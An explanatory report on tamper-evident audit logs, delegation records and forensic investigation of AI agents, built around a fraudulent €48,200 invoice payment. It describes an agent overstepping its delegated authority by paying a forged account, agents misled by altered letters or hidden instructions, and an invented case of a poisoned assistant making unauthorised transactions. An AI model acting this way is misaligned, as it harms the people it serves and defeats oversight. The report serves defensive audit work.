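A MAC (message authentication code) is a kind of checksum that requires the key. After each step the machine erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after record 4 finds k₅ but cannot use it to forge a tag for record 2, because nobody can run H backwards. A trusted party who kept k₁ can recompute every key and check every tag. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

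In the simple version, anyone who can check the tags can also forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that an auditor can verify a log without being able to forge one.

Changing keys protect only the entries from before the break-in. After that, the intruder controls the recorder and can write anything plausible. Changing keys also offer little protection against the log's owner. If the company generated k₁ itself and kept a copy, it can rebuild the whole log, and the supplier in the invoice dispute distrusts the company. Signing an ordinary log once the complaint arrives does not solve the problem either. As Nian and colleagues point out, a late signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the signing, but it does not cover the eleven days before.

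### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

A hash chain is awkward when an auditor should see only part of a log. To show that record 2 belongs to a chain ending in h₄, the company also has to reveal records 3 and 4, and in a long log it has to reveal everything that came later. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

a₁ = H(r₁), a₂ = H(r₂), a₃ = H(r₃), a₄ = H(r₄)

b = H(a₁ ∥ a₂), c = H(a₃ ∥ a₄)

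M = H(b ∥ c).

The last value, M, is the root. If an outsider already holds M, the company can prove that record 2 is in the log by handing over r₂, a₁ and c. The outsider computes H(r₂), joins it to a₁ to get b, joins b to c and compares the result with M. Records 1, 3 and 4 stay private.

The proof needs about log₂ N hashes for N records. With a million records that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The supplier could check the entry for its own payment without seeing what the company paid anyone else.

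### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder combines these techniques in one system. For each action, it stores what the model proposed, which rules the framework checked, who approved it, what ran and what changed as a result. It also stores hashes of the sources the agent consulted and of the software in use, and a pointer to the agent that delegated the work. In the invoice run, the payment's entry would include a hash of the altered PDF, so an investigator could trace the payment directly to the letter. The design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

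The recorder chains the events and groups them into epochs, 100 events each in the main tests. When an epoch closes, it builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links that root to the previous epoch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁).

It then publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that no single owner can rewrite it. This step is called anchoring. The company keeps the events themselves, encrypted if it wants, and can give an auditor the keys to individual events.

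Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, adding one layer of protection at a time.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

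The 90% figures again come from the last event, one of the ten positions tested. The Merkle layer caught that case because the auditor could compare the event with the hash stored when its epoch closed. An attacker who can also replace those stored hashes would defeat this check. According to the paper, detecting a cut to the log after a break-in requires a copy kept elsewhere.

In the bottom row, the company keeps two internally consistent logs and shows one to the insurer and the other to the supplier. Neither the insurer nor the supplier can detect this alone, but anchoring exposes it because only one version matches the published root.

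The full system takes 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging, so it adds about 27 microseconds, not the roughly 48 stated in the abstract. Storage rises from 272 to 512 bytes per event. One event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder has to prepare and sign the anchor. A working system could do this in the background. Replaying five real runs of the programming harness SWE-agent, with 38 events in total, also gave small delays.

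The paper also tests how easily investigators can find evidence, where structured fields matter more than cryptography. In a simulated attack, a text search for safety checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search on the structured fields returned only the relevant record. The gap would probably be smaller in a real investigation, because the researchers wrote both the queries and the failures. Still, a company could get this benefit without using a blockchain.

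### Blockchain or timestamping service

A timestamping service is a simpler kind of anchor. The company sends it h₄, and the service adds the time, signs the two together and returns them. The service never receives the records. An auditor who trusts the service can be sure that the four records existed in exactly this form at that minute.

Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a blockchain for disputes between organisations, because the parties don't have to agree in advance on whose service to trust. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, they say, a timestamping service or a transparency log (a public list of hashes that its operator can only add to) may be cheaper and simpler. They support these comparisons by argument only, since their experiments include no alternative to the blockchain.

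A blockchain has one technical advantage over plain timestamps. A timestamping service signs whatever it receives, so the company could have two versions of its log stamped and show them to different readers, each with a valid stamp. On a blockchain, everyone could see two roots for the same epoch under the same identity. A transparency log offers similar protection if somebody monitors it.

A blockchain reduces the need for prior agreement but doesn't remove it. The auditor has to know which blockchain identity belongs to the company, and Agent Flight Recorder leaves the operator to publish this separately. The auditor also needs the events themselves, which the blockchain doesn't hold, so somebody must have arranged to preserve and disclose them. A supplier and a customer who already have a contract could just as easily name a timestamping service in it. To rule out a second version of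 the record, the company could email its latest hash to its auditor and main suppliers every evening. A blockchain seems worth the trouble mainly when agents do business for organisations that have no earlier relationship and accept no common authority.

Cost isn't a serious obstacle to anchoring. The paper estimates that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself, though both figures depend on assumed fees. If the payables company logs ten events per payment, or 360,000 a year, it would pay about $8 a year on the cheaper network. The delay before anchoring matters more. An epoch of 100 events would take roughly half an hour of office time to fill, and its events have no outside protection until it closes. A large payment to a changed account should probably trigger an anchor immediately.

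### Ledgers under load

Cryptography can't protect a record that was never written to the file. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how often records go missing when several processes write to an audit ledger at once. The ledger held the decision, execution, receipt and closing entry for every action when actions came one at a time, but it lost records without warning when there were more writers. The paper has a single author and hasn't passed peer review, but almost nobody else has tested this.

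| Writers at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 damaged lines in the ledger. The program that read it skipped such lines without reporting them, so an auditor would not have known about them without a separate check that counts them.

A hash chain might not reveal that a record was lost. Suppose two agents read h₅ as the latest hash and each adds a sixth record. If one record overwrites the other, the surviving chain is valid and shows no gap. If both survive, the chain splits in two and verification fails even though nobody tampered with it. Agent Flight Recorder avoids both outcomes by sending all events through a single writer.

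Jing fixed the ledger by locking the file during each write and waiting until the operating system had forced the data onto the disk. The ledger then lost no records in any of the five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The payables company, which logs a few events a minute, would rarely have lost records even without the fix, but a company that runs hundreds of agents against one ledger would lose them continually. A figure for logging overhead is therefore of little use unless the test also confirmed that every record survived.

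Ledgers also become slower to search as they grow, which matters when the permission check looks up whether somebody has already used an approval. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds. Jing cut this to 0.83 milliseconds by changing the program to read backwards from the end, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. An auditor can wait that long, but an attacker could submit very old approvals to slow down the check.

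### Existing projects and missing logs

Few agent systems have anything like this protection. Nian and colleagues checked a dozen existing approaches to agent safety, tracing and audit against their five conditions and found that only two had any form of tamper-evident record.

They also scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and report 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with gaps this basic are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That may be true, but the scan didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct a run, and counts from automatic scanners can include many false positives. When they scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the same tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.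 For the six projects, the 134 findings in the scanner's highest confidence tier are safer to rely on than the full 617.

Without a proper log, investigators may have only the text that the agents produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) presents a way to work out which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. The effect on a single word is too small to notice, but an auditor who holds all the keys can move a window along the text and calculate how well each stretch matches each agent's key. A sudden change in the best match marks the point where another agent took over.

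In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. It did much worse on the harder task of identifying which agent was responsible for a failed run from a transcript with all names removed. Other methods succeeded in at most 4.2% of cases and this one in 21.5% to 24.5%, so an investigator who relied on it would still accuse the wrong agent about three times out of four.

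The method also works only if every agent has used its key from the start, so a company has to adopt it before any logs go missing. It can identify which agent wrote a text, but not which tools an agent called or whether it followed a rule. In the invoice case, the surviving text would be the final reply that all fourteen invoices had been paid. The payables agent wrote all of it, so the method would identify that agent but would not show that a second agent had been involved.

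## The case for recording delegated authority across systems

A sealed log can prove that the payables agent sent €48,200 to the thief's account at 09:03:40, but it may not show whether the agent was allowed to accept a new account number on another agent's word or, if so, who allowed it. People who want records of delegated authority consider this the most serious gap, because responsibility for the loss can depend on the answer. If the employee's instruction covered only accounts the company had already approved, the payables agent exceeded its authority, and its developer may have to explain why. If the head of finance had let the checking agent confirm changes of bank details, both agents stayed within their authority and the arrangement was at fault.

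*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sets the general goal that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that do all of this reliably from end to end. It also recommends keeping separate graphs of authority and information. Here, the authority graph shows how authority passed from the employee to the payables agent and on to the checking agent, while the information graph shows how information travelled from the altered letter through both agents and into the payment. The thief's letter is a source in the information graph but has no authority to pass on. With the information graph alone, an investigator can follow the false number to the bank but can't tell whether anyone had authority to rely on it.

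### Two histories behind the same log

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) argues that ordinary logs and traces can't fill this gap, however complete they are. Mishra and Sharad both work for Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. They define a delegation as a lasting permission that a person or service gives an agent, which can remain in force after any single run ends.

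Suppose the payables agent had two instructions in force that Monday. The employee had told it to pay the week's invoices to approved accounts. The head of finance had given it a standing instruction to approve a change of bank details once the checking agent confirmed the change. The table lists five log events and two possible answers to the question of whose instruction the agents were following.

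| Event in the log | Authority in history A | Authority in history B |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:15, payables agent lists the invoices due | Employee | Employee |
| 09:03:02, payables agent calls the checking agent | Employee | Head of finance |
| 09:03:15, checking agent opens the PDF | Employee | Head of finance |
| 09:03:31, checking agent reports the number as confirmed | Employee | Head of finance |
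| 09:03:40, payables agent pays €48,200 | Employee | Employee |

In history A, the payables agent had no authority to accept a new account, so it overstepped by paying into it. In history B, the agent found the change of bank while processing invoices and handled it under the standing instruction. The new account then counted as approved, so the payment was within the employee's instruction, and the head of finance would have to explain why the standing instruction left out the phone call.

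The left-hand column is the same in both histories. A trace doesn't help, because it shows which operation started which, and the payables agent called the checking agent either way. Mishra and Sharad turn this into a proof. Let E be the events, R the causal links between them, a the other logged details (such as times, agents and files) and A the assignment of events to delegations. Ordinary logging then works like a function that drops A:

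F(E, R, a, A) = (E, R, a).

Histories A and B differ only in which instruction each event is assigned to, so F produces the same log for both. No analysis of that log can recover the assignment. With five events and two instructions, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and all of them fit the log equally well.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its premise that no logged detail reveals the delegation. Nian and colleagues similarly showed that nobody can check a rule if the required field is missing. Real logs often contain clues. If the payables agent used a different credential for each instruction, for example, the log would separate the two histories. An investigator could also ask the head of finance. The proof therefore means that anyone who wants certainty has to record the delegation while the agent is working, although an investigation without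 that record may still succeed.

The usual substitutes rely on guesswork. An analyst might group everything one agent did within two minutes, but in history B the agent acted on both instructions within that time. A plain task number works better until a retry or handover starts a new task under the same delegation. It also can't show that one delegation came from another.

### What a delegation record needs

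Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements:

- Every event carries a lasting identifier for the delegation behind it.
- The record keeps authority separate from causal order, so that one trace can contain several delegations and one delegation can span several traces.
- When an agent passes on some of its authority, the new delegation refers back to the old one. An investigator can then search for a delegation together with everything that descends from it.
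- All tools use common terms for actions and resources.

They add that a trusted program must issue the identifiers and tie each one to an authenticated person if the records have to serve as evidence. If agents could choose their own identifiers, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to someone else's delegation.

Mishra and Sharad's proposed Common Information Model covers who may issue the identifier, how delegations relate to one another and what a missing identifier means. An extra field in an OpenTelemetry trace could carry the identifier but wouldn't settle these points. Each event in the model has seven required fields: the time, an event identifier, the delegation, the person who gave the authority, the agent, the tool and the type of action. An optional field records the parent delegation, and a company would have to treat it as compulsory for every handover. In the invoice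 run, the checking agent would work under a new delegation, whose parent would be the employee's instruction in history A and the head of finance's in history B, so the parent field would settle the dispute.

A gateway between the agents and their tools records the events but doesn't block anything, unlike the permission checks that supporters of sealed records favour. It authenticates the person, issues the identifier, attaches it to later calls and translates each tool's operations into the common terms. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway logs it as "unbound". This partly solves the problem of the empty approval field, because an auditor can distinguish a call without recorded authority from a call that nobody logged. The gateway works only for calls that pass through it.

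The model deliberately leaves out the content of calls. Its basic vocabulary has four verbs (read, write, share and invoke). The payment to the thief would probably count as "invoke", the same verb used for starting a routine report. Companies can add verbs, but they would still need a separate tool-call record for the amount and the account number.

Someone could try to evade the model by splitting a suspicious job into small pieces. Mishra and Sharad imagine an insider who issues ten delegations, each to read one sensitive document, and an eleventh to share all ten documents. No single delegation looks alarming, but all eleven carry the insider's name, so a search by person would find them all.

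### How the model performed

To test how much information is lost when traces lack delegation identifiers, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. The agents read from several tools in parallel, handed work to other agents, or retried failed steps many times. The gateway recorded the true delegation of each event, and they measured how much of each delegation other methods could recover.

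| Kind of work | Separate pieces per delegation (median) | Events recovered by trace alone (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 35 | 6% |
| Handovers between agents | 1 | 100% |
| Many retries | 55 | 4% |

The first and last rows are strong evidence against treating a trace as the unit of responsibility. In the middle row, which is closest to the invoice case, a trace recovered every event in the median delegation, but about one delegation in 20 lost at least half its events. Mishra and Sharad attribute the high median to their set-up, which happened to produce one connected trace for each delegation. They may be right, but the case for the handover problem then rests on the proof rather than the experiment.

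Their other main measure, ambiguity, is harder to trust. It is meant to count how many ways of grouping the events fit the log, with 1 as the perfect score. Grouping by trace scores 1 on the parallel reads, although it missed 94% of a typical delegation. The text and the results table also attribute some of the same figures to different methods.

The model's perfect scores follow from its design, since the gateway records each delegation and the test then looks up that record. They also apply only to events that the gateway covered, and the simulation sent 80% of calls through it.

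The overhead looks small. In a trial with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the new fields increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added no more than 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad estimate that an analyst's typical search would take one to three steps instead of six to 14, but they counted the steps themselves and didn't time any analysts.

### When a run crosses company boundaries

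A gateway can issue consistent identifiers inside one company, but the checking agent might belong to an outside verification firm. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar situation. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong, but each company's log covers only its own part.

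The first difficulty is identity, because a name like "agent-42" means nothing outside the company that chose it, and the verification firm may have an agent-42 of its own. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose giving each agent an identifier within a named domain and a short-lived credential tied to a key that the agent holds, so that outsiders can check who is calling. Older systems may not support this. On a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, the engineer Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access on someone's behalf. An API key shows that the caller has the key, but not who authorized the caller to act.

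Clocks that disagree can also mislead an investigator. The checking agent confirmed the number nine seconds before the payment. If the verification firm's clock runs ten seconds fast, its log records the confirmation at 09:03:41, one second after the payment. An investigator who merges the two logs by time would conclude that the payables agent paid without waiting for an answer. An identifier that links each event to the one that prompted it avoids this error, because the order no longer depends on the clocks.

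The two companies may also describe the same event differently. The verification firm might log "document verified" with a fingerprint of the PDF, while the payables company logs "reply received" with the text of the reply. Even if an investigator can match the entries, neither company has a reason to believe the other's log. Seals would show that nobody has changed either log since it was sealed, but the logs can still contradict each other if one was false from the start.

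### The audit architecture proposed to the IETF

Kühlewind, of Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, published their proposal as an Internet-Draft in May 2026 and revised it on 7 September. An Internet-Draft is a working document, valid for at most six months, that individuals can submit without the IETF's endorsement. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting to set up a working group on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The draft is therefore a proposal by two people, and a company cannot claim to meet it as a standard.

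It has four types of record, which would look like this for the invoice run.

| Record | What it captures | Invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies, approvals and refusals | The employee's instruction to pay the week's invoices |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with what scope and limits | Payables agent to checking agent; may read the mailbox; expires at 09:33 |
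| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, with the state before and after, the cause and the person or agent responsible | Approval of the new account, if anybody gave it |
| Action | What happened at the tool or service | The payment order as the bank received it |

An auditor can work out which permissions were in force at 09:03:40 by replaying the authorization transitions in sequence. The bank's record is useful because it describes the request the bank received, regardless of what the payables agent reports.

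Each call carries an audit context so that records from different companies can be linked. Like the Trace Context header, it identifies the whole run and the event that led to the call, but it adds the chain of people and agents so far. It can travel in the agent's access token or in the headers of a web request. When the checking agent opens the mailbox, the mail provider would receive the chain "employee, payables agent, checking agent" and could log it without contacting the payables company. The draft also puts a cryptographic version of the chain in the token, separate from this plain list for tracing. A later specification would have to define how to reconcile the two versions.

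The scopes in the draft's examples, such as `email.send` and `calendar.write`, describe access to services. They would show that the checking agent was allowed to read the mailbox, but not that the payables agent was entitled to rely on its answer. No tool corresponds to deciding whether a letter is genuine, so somebody would have to write that limit into the delegation. The flight example has the same problem. The user's instruction would include the word "cheap", but an auditor would have to read what each agent told the next to find where it was dropped.

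Attestation is an optional addition that ties a record to the software that produced it. In its weakest form, an agent signs its own statement. In remote attestation, a machine supplies evidence of what software it is running and how it is configured, and a separate verifier checks this evidence against reference values. The payables company could then confirm that the verification firm was running the approved version of the checking agent, with its recorder switched on. Attestation wouldn't show whether the check was any good, because an approved program can still accept a forged letter. It also doesn't prove when a record was created, which is why Kühlewind and Birkholz combine it with a transparency log.

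### Sharif's record format and its rivals

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, concentrates on the format of a single record. The 19 August version has twelve mandatory fields. Some identify the record, the session, the agent and its software version, while others give the action's time, type, details and outcome. Others show how thoroughly the agent's identity was verified and link the record to the previous one by identifier and hash. The twelfth, `record_phase`, shows whether the entry was written before, during or after the action. An entry approving the payment is evidence that a check came first only if it was written before the payment.

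Sharif's record of a delegation names the receiving agent and its trust level and includes a hash of the task description. Constraints and a time limit are optional. The record has no field for the person the agent acts for, so histories A and B could produce identical records here too. The format also replaces the inputs and outputs of calls with hashes to protect privacy. An investigator who obtains the payment order from another system can check whether it matches the record, but can't read the account number from the record.

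The proposals also use similar names for different things. For Mishra and Sharad, an event's parent delegation is the delegation that gave it authority. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example of an action record, the parent is the interaction that motivated the action. In Sharif's format, it is simply the previous record in the session. A program that treated Sharif's parent as a cause could identify an unrelated invoice as the cause of the payment to the thief because the agent logged the invoice just before it. Two companies' records can therefore be incompatible even if both have a "parent" field.

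There are other candidates. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the log's operator signs every entry so that an agent can't forge its own history. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) defines five types of audit and a package of evidence for regulators. *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026) aims to connect an agent's actions to a responsible human without a global identifier that would let others track that person everywhere. A company that adopts any of these formats now will probably have to convert its records later.

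The formal international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is further along. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. National standards bodies could vote on the draft until 10 February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage, while a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. ISO then listed it as under publication, though StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still showed a final draft in September. The standard's official summary covers AI systems in general and doesn't mention delegation between agents, so a company shouldn't assume that following the standard will be enough to record delegated authority. Sharif's draft claims to support the standard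 but describes it as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, so the claim needs checking against the final text.

### Getting the other company's records

Critics object that a common format doesn't make anyone share records. After the theft, the verification firm has good reason to withhold its records, which would show that it confirmed a bank account based on an emailed PDF. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude.

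Their September revision offers a partial answer. Each agent could keep its own store of records and send copies to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. The payables company would then hold the verification firm's account of the check before either of them knew about the fraud, and the firm couldn't replace it later without being noticed. The payables agent could also wait for that record before it pays. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that this places more trust in each agent's operator than an independent store would, since the operator still decides what to record.

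Honest companies also have reasons to withhold the audit context, which reveals that a workflow exists, roughly how large it is, how it is organised and who took part earlier. A verification firm that serves several competitors could learn a lot about each of them. The first version of the draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, suggests replacing the chain at a company's border with an opaque identifier that only that company can decode. This protects the company's business secrets, but an outside auditor then needs the company's cooperation to read the chain, and the company may not want to cooperate in a dispute.

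Companies can also publish only a hash of each record in a transparency log. The verification firm could then keep its files private until a court ordered it to produce them, but it would have to publish the hashes before the dispute began.

A contract can require a company to share its records, which a common format can't do. The payables company could refuse to use a verification firm unless it agrees to hand over its records within, say, five days of a complaint. A common format makes such a clause much easier to write, because the two companies can name the records and fields they expect. The clause wouldn't help the supplier directly, since the supplier has no contract with the verification firm and would need the payables company or a court to obtain the records.

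## The case for forensic readiness

A contract that entitles the payables company to the verification firm's records is of little use if the firm has already deleted them. The supplier in the invoice case took eleven days to complain. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) found that the AI assistant OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old each time it starts. Specialists in digital forensics, who recover and interpret evidence from computers, therefore want companies to practise forensic readiness, which means deciding before anything goes wrong which evidence an investigation would need and making sure that somebody can retrieve it.

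*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes forensics from ordinary debugging because forensic findings have to withstand a challenge from outside. An engineer who traces a fault only has to convince colleagues who want it fixed, but an investigator of the €48,200 payment has to convince an insurer, a court or the supplier's lawyer, and at least one of them will have a reason to disagree. The insurer may ask whether anyone changed the PDF after the theft, or whether the investigator tested the same model that accepted the false account number. Even a careful investigator can't answer such questions after the complaint if nobody kept the right records during the run.

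### The stages of an investigation

The forensic guide from NIST, the US standards institute, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a similar sequence but make preservation a separate stage. In the invoice case, the investigator would first identify and copy the evidence, including the PDF, the mailbox, the bank statement and both agents' records. To preserve the evidence, the investigator would hash each copy, store it where nobody can change it and log every transfer. They would then analyse the evidence to work out what happened and why, and report their conclusions with the uncertainty in each.

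The log of transfers is the chain of custody, which shows who held each item and when. A seal can show that nobody has changed the payment record since the company wrote it, but the chain of custody is needed to show that the copy in court is the one the investigator took. If an employee forwards the PDF to a lawyer, the other side can ask whether it is the file that the checking agent opened, and a hash from the original run would settle that question.

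Some evidence disappears quickly, so Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise investigators to collect evidence in order from most to least volatile. This can conflict with the need to stop the damage, because shutting down a machine erases its memory. *CUSTOS* (2026) recommends preserving volatile evidence before any containment step that would destroy it, and letting a warning sign trigger preservation before anyone has confirmed an incident. For example, if an alert holds a payment to a new account, the system could save the agents' state at the same moment.

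Older forensic guides cover volatility and custody, but they don't describe model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts, retrieved documents or tool-call records in any detail. The deployed system also keeps changing as its operator edits settings and its provider updates the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-level order of volatility for AI systems. The right-hand column applies it to the invoice.

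| Evidence, most volatile first | What an investigator might find after eleven days |
|---|---|
| Working state of the model on its processor | Nothing |
| Context window, the full text the model received for one answer | Only what the harness logged |
| Network and tool traffic in transit | Only what somebody was capturing at the time |
| Memory of the machine that ran the harness | Probably nothing useful |
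| Logs of requests to the model | Depends on the deletion schedule |
| Documents the agent can search | The mailbox as it is now, perhaps without the letter |
| Tool-call records and the agent's saved memory | Probably available if the harness kept them |
| Model weights | With the provider, if it has kept that version |
| Training data and its history | With the provider |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the durable evidence at the bottom of this list is often the most informative about the cause, but the party that suffers the harm usually can't access it. The invoice case is a partial exception. The most informative evidence there is probably the checking agent's context window, which would contain the text of the altered letter. The company could have saved that text at almost no cost, but only during the run.

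### What each level of access allows

How much of the system an investigator can access limits what they can conclude. White-box access covers the model's weights and training data as well as the records of its use. Grey-box access covers the deployed system, including logs, prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and settings, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and timing, so the investigator has to ask the provider for anything else. Real cases often fall between these levels.

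Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate them with an invented case in which a financial advisory firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate.

| Investigator and access | What they find | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, white-box | The behaviour is linked to poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job) | High |
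| Advisory firm, grey-box | The retrieved document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the firm's policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator, black-box | The assistant was systematically harmful, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

The regulator has to experiment on a surrogate that imitates the assistant, and the provider has already updated the real model. To prevent this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. No standard way to do this exists yet.

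The confidence levels in the table are part of the invented story, so they aren't evidence that white-box investigations reach firmer conclusions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. The provider may also be at fault. Here it blames its own data, but if it had reported that its model was fine, neither of the other investigators could have checked that claim.

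More access isn't always more useful, either. If the company runs both agents in the invoice case, grey-box access is enough to show that the checking agent read an altered letter and reported the number in it, and access to the weights would add little. But if a verification firm runs the checking agent, the company has only black-box access to it. The company can see its own request and the reply "confirmed", but can't tell whether the agent read a forged letter, followed a hidden instruction or never opened a document.

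Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, would settle the limits before the system starts. The company would publish a signed readiness profile that lists which channels it records, which it knows it doesn't, and what it keeps for later tests. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that the company never planned to keep from evidence that has gone missing. Every finding would also carry a tier:

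- E0: an ordinary trace supports only a hypothesis.
- E1: a sealed record, with proof that no entries are missing from the recorded channels, supports a description of what happened.
- E2: repeated reruns that test the suspected cause support a claim about causation.
- E3: matching records from independent organisations support naming a responsible person or company.

Under the tiers, a company that prepares nothing stays at E0 however hard it investigates afterwards. That seems too strict for the invoice, where the bank statement and the supplier's copy of its letter establish a good deal without a sealed log. The tiers are more convincing as a warning against blaming an agent's developer solely because the agent made the payment.

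### What a disk reveals about OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert describe their work on OpenClaw as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They read its source code to see where it might store data. Then they installed it on a Linux virtual machine and performed one action at a time, such as sending a message, adding a calendar entry or starting a subagent (a helper that takes on part of a task). After each action, they saved an image of the disk and compared it with the previous one to see which files the action had created, changed, renamed or deleted. They then filtered out unrelated system activity and checked the recovered data against what they had typed in.

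They sort the evidence into five classes.

| Class | Question | Example in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent arrive at its actions? | Reasoning text in the session transcript |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent able to do? | Settings file and its older backups |
| Knowledge and recall | What did the agent know? | Daily memory files |
| Communication | Who told it what, and what could the user see? | Telegram and WhatsApp messages, uploaded files |
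| Actions and effects | What did the agent do? | Tool calls with their results, logs of scheduled jobs |

An examination follows roughly the same order. The investigator establishes how the agent was set up, reconstructs what information it had, traces its conversations and builds a timeline of its actions. The investigator then moves to attribution, which means interpreting how the evidence already recovered fits together.

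The session transcripts were the richest source of evidence. They hold messages, tool calls and results, and each result includes the identifier of its call. Deleting a session doesn't erase its transcript, because OpenClaw only renames the file and removes it from an index. If a tool call appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. But those logs would probably be gone after eleven days.

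OpenClaw doesn't save the full context that the model received, and it doesn't explicitly log which tools were available at a given moment. Some model providers also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the transcript can't contain the full reasoning. When the main agent hands work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript marks the request as coming from the user, which could easily mislead an investigator. If the payables agent worked this way, someone who read only the checking agent's transcript would conclude that the employee had asked for the bank check. The session identifiers that link the two transcripts would correct the mistake.

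Gruber and Hilgert checked whether the five classes fit other systems by comparing them with published studies of the ChatGPT mobile app and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together. All the AI-specific evidence in those studies fitted the classes. But the AutoGen study had recovered no structured records of tool calls, partly because AutoGen had phased out its runtime logging. Even skilled investigators can't make up for missing logs after an incident.

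### Who started the action?

To attribute actions, Gruber and Hilgert propose placing each one on a scale. The user may have directly instructed it, the agent may have derived it by interpreting an ambiguous instruction, or the agent may have initiated it autonomously. If the evidence doesn't show which, the action is classified as indeterminate.

The thirteen ordinary payments in the invoice run were directly instructed. The request to check the new bank details was probably an interpretation, because the employee had asked only for payment. The payment to the thief was an interpretation if the payables agent was acting only on the employee's instruction, but directly instructed if the agent relied on the head of finance's standing instruction. If the log fits both histories, the classification is indeterminate. Saving the thief's account number in the supplier file for future payments,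 when nobody had asked for that, would be an autonomously initiated action.

The scale has no category for an attacker's instruction. If the letter had contained a hidden instruction to pay a second invoice, that payment would come neither from the user nor from the agent's own initiative. An investigator would need another category, or at least a note of the instruction's source. The scale also measures autonomy rather than blame. A company can be at fault for a payment it directly instructed if the instruction was careless.

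### Why running the agent again may not reproduce the decision

An investigator can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by repeating the same steps. This is harder with an AI agent because the software usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the language model assigns. A single different token can lead to a different tool call, whose result changes what the model reads afterwards.

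Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run, even when they held constant every setting they controlled. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. They attribute the variation to random sampling, small differences in the context that the harness assembles, and outside services that return different answers at different times. The settings files and folder structure stayed the same across runs, while the reasoning, the choice of tools and the agent's own notes varied.

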